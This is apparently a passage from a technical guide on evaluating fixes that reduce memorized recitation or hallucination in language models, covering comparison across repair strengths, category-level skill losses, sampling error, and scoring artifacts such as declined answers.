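Most repairs can be made stronger or weaker, and testing at a single strength can make either of two repairs look better. Suppose repair A cuts recitation to 5% and keeps 70% of a model's arithmetic, while repair B cuts recitation to 20% and keeps 90%. These figures don't show which is better, because the two repairs leave different amounts of recitation. If B keeps only 60% when strengthened to reach 5% recitation, and A keeps 85% when weakened to 20%, then A is better at 5% and B is better at 20%. To find where the better choice changes, a developer has to measure both repairs across their full range of strengths.

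To test a repair made during training, the developer should train models with and without the repair until they do equally well on the wanted skills, and then compare how much they recite. Otherwise, a method that merely slows training can look like a successful repair, because a model that has learned less has usually memorized less too. The comparison of fill-in-the-middle with left-to-right training nearly met this standard. It also showed that one measure of recitation isn't enough, because the ranking of the two methods changed with the length of the passage and the number of copies.

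### Look for losses in particular skills

A large loss on a small share of problems can barely change the average score. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared models of up to 10 billion parameters with models of at least 70 billion. The larger models did worse on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems, by an average of 28.4 percentage points. Those problems are 7.7% of the total, so the loss lowers the overall score by only 2.2 points. A gain of 2.4 points on the remaining problems would offset this.

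The researchers picked these problems because the large models had done worse on them, so chance has probably exaggerated the gap. A developer looking for damage this way should use one set of runs to find the affected problems and another to measure the damage. Choosing the categories in advance is better still. For example, after the edit that removed memorized text from OLMo-2, a separate arithmetic test revealed a drop in performance that perplexity had not.

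Each category also needs enough questions. With 50 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the sampling error is about 6.5 points, so a real loss of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Giving both models the same questions and counting how many answers changed makes the comparison more sensitive.

Accuracy tests can miss some changes. In GPT-2 Small, Memory Dial changed accuracy on unseen questions by at most 0.4 points on any of the five tests as α rose from 0 to 1. But the model's answers to the same prompt became more alike, and the average share of tokens that two answers had in common rose from 37% to 53%. Most of the prompts asked for something with a settled answer, such as the capital of France, where less variety may be an improvement. The same change would be a loss in a model that people use to write stories, but Zhang and Emami didn't test that case.

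A repair for hallucination can do damage that ordinary tests of knowledge would also miss. A developer might reduce fabrication by training on fewer one-off facts. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, argue that this also makes a model less likely to state something new and true. Discoveries and fabrications are both statements that the training data don't contain.

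They assume that some unseen statements form a "frontier", where the training data make a statement plausible without settling whether it is true. If a model's statements on the frontier are true with average probability γ, then

expected discoveries ÷ expected false statements on the frontier = γ ÷ (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.2, the model makes one discovery for every four false statements. Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove upper and lower limits on discovery that rise with the singleton rate. Suppose every frontier statement has a 20% chance of being true, half of the model's unseen statements are on the frontier, and the model is calibrated. Discoveries then make up 3 to 6% of its output at a singleton rate of 30%, and 1 to 2% at a rate of 10%.

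They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. They varied the singleton rate in the training data and counted how often a model exactly reproduced a target published after its knowledge cutoff. More singletons consistently led to more discoveries in two families of models, and the variety of the training data didn't explain the effect. Scientists had already found these targets, so the experiments don't show how often a model would discover something nobody knew.

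Miao and Kearns' repair, which repeats some training examples, might do similar damage. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that the link between singletons and discovery weakened when repeated training made models less calibrated. Miao and Kearns leave open whether repetition makes models worse at learning general rules, such as those of arithmetic.

### Lost skill, withheld answers or scoring

A score can fall after a repair because the model declines more questions, even if it could still answer them correctly. To check for this, the developer can tell the model that wrong answers carry no penalty and ask for its best guess, as in Kalai and colleagues' open-rubric tests. If accuracy returns to its old level, the repair only made the model decline more often.

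The scoring can also make a model appear to have lost an ability. In the set of arguments where the right answer was always "Yes", a repair that made a model slightly more inclined to say "No" could take its score from near 100% to near zero without affecting its logic. Mixing valid and invalid arguments would prevent this. In the quotation task, a model that chose "fonder" might have meant to continue the sentence and end it with "heavy". McKenzie and colleagues suggest adding a full stop to each option to rule that out.

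The measured damage also depends on whether one uses loss or accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right one of two answers a probability of 40% before a repair and 10% afterwards. Its loss on that question rises from 0.92 to 2.30, but its accuracy doesn't change, because the wrong answer was more likely both times. If the probability instead falls from 51% to 49%, the loss barely changes, but the model's answer goes from right to wrong.

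If the score stays low when the model has to answer and both the format and the measure are changed, the model has probably lost some skill. Retraining can then show how much it has lost. Shilov and colleagues used retraining to check whether knowledge of biology was gone. The retraining examples must not include the test questions, or the model may memorize the answers.
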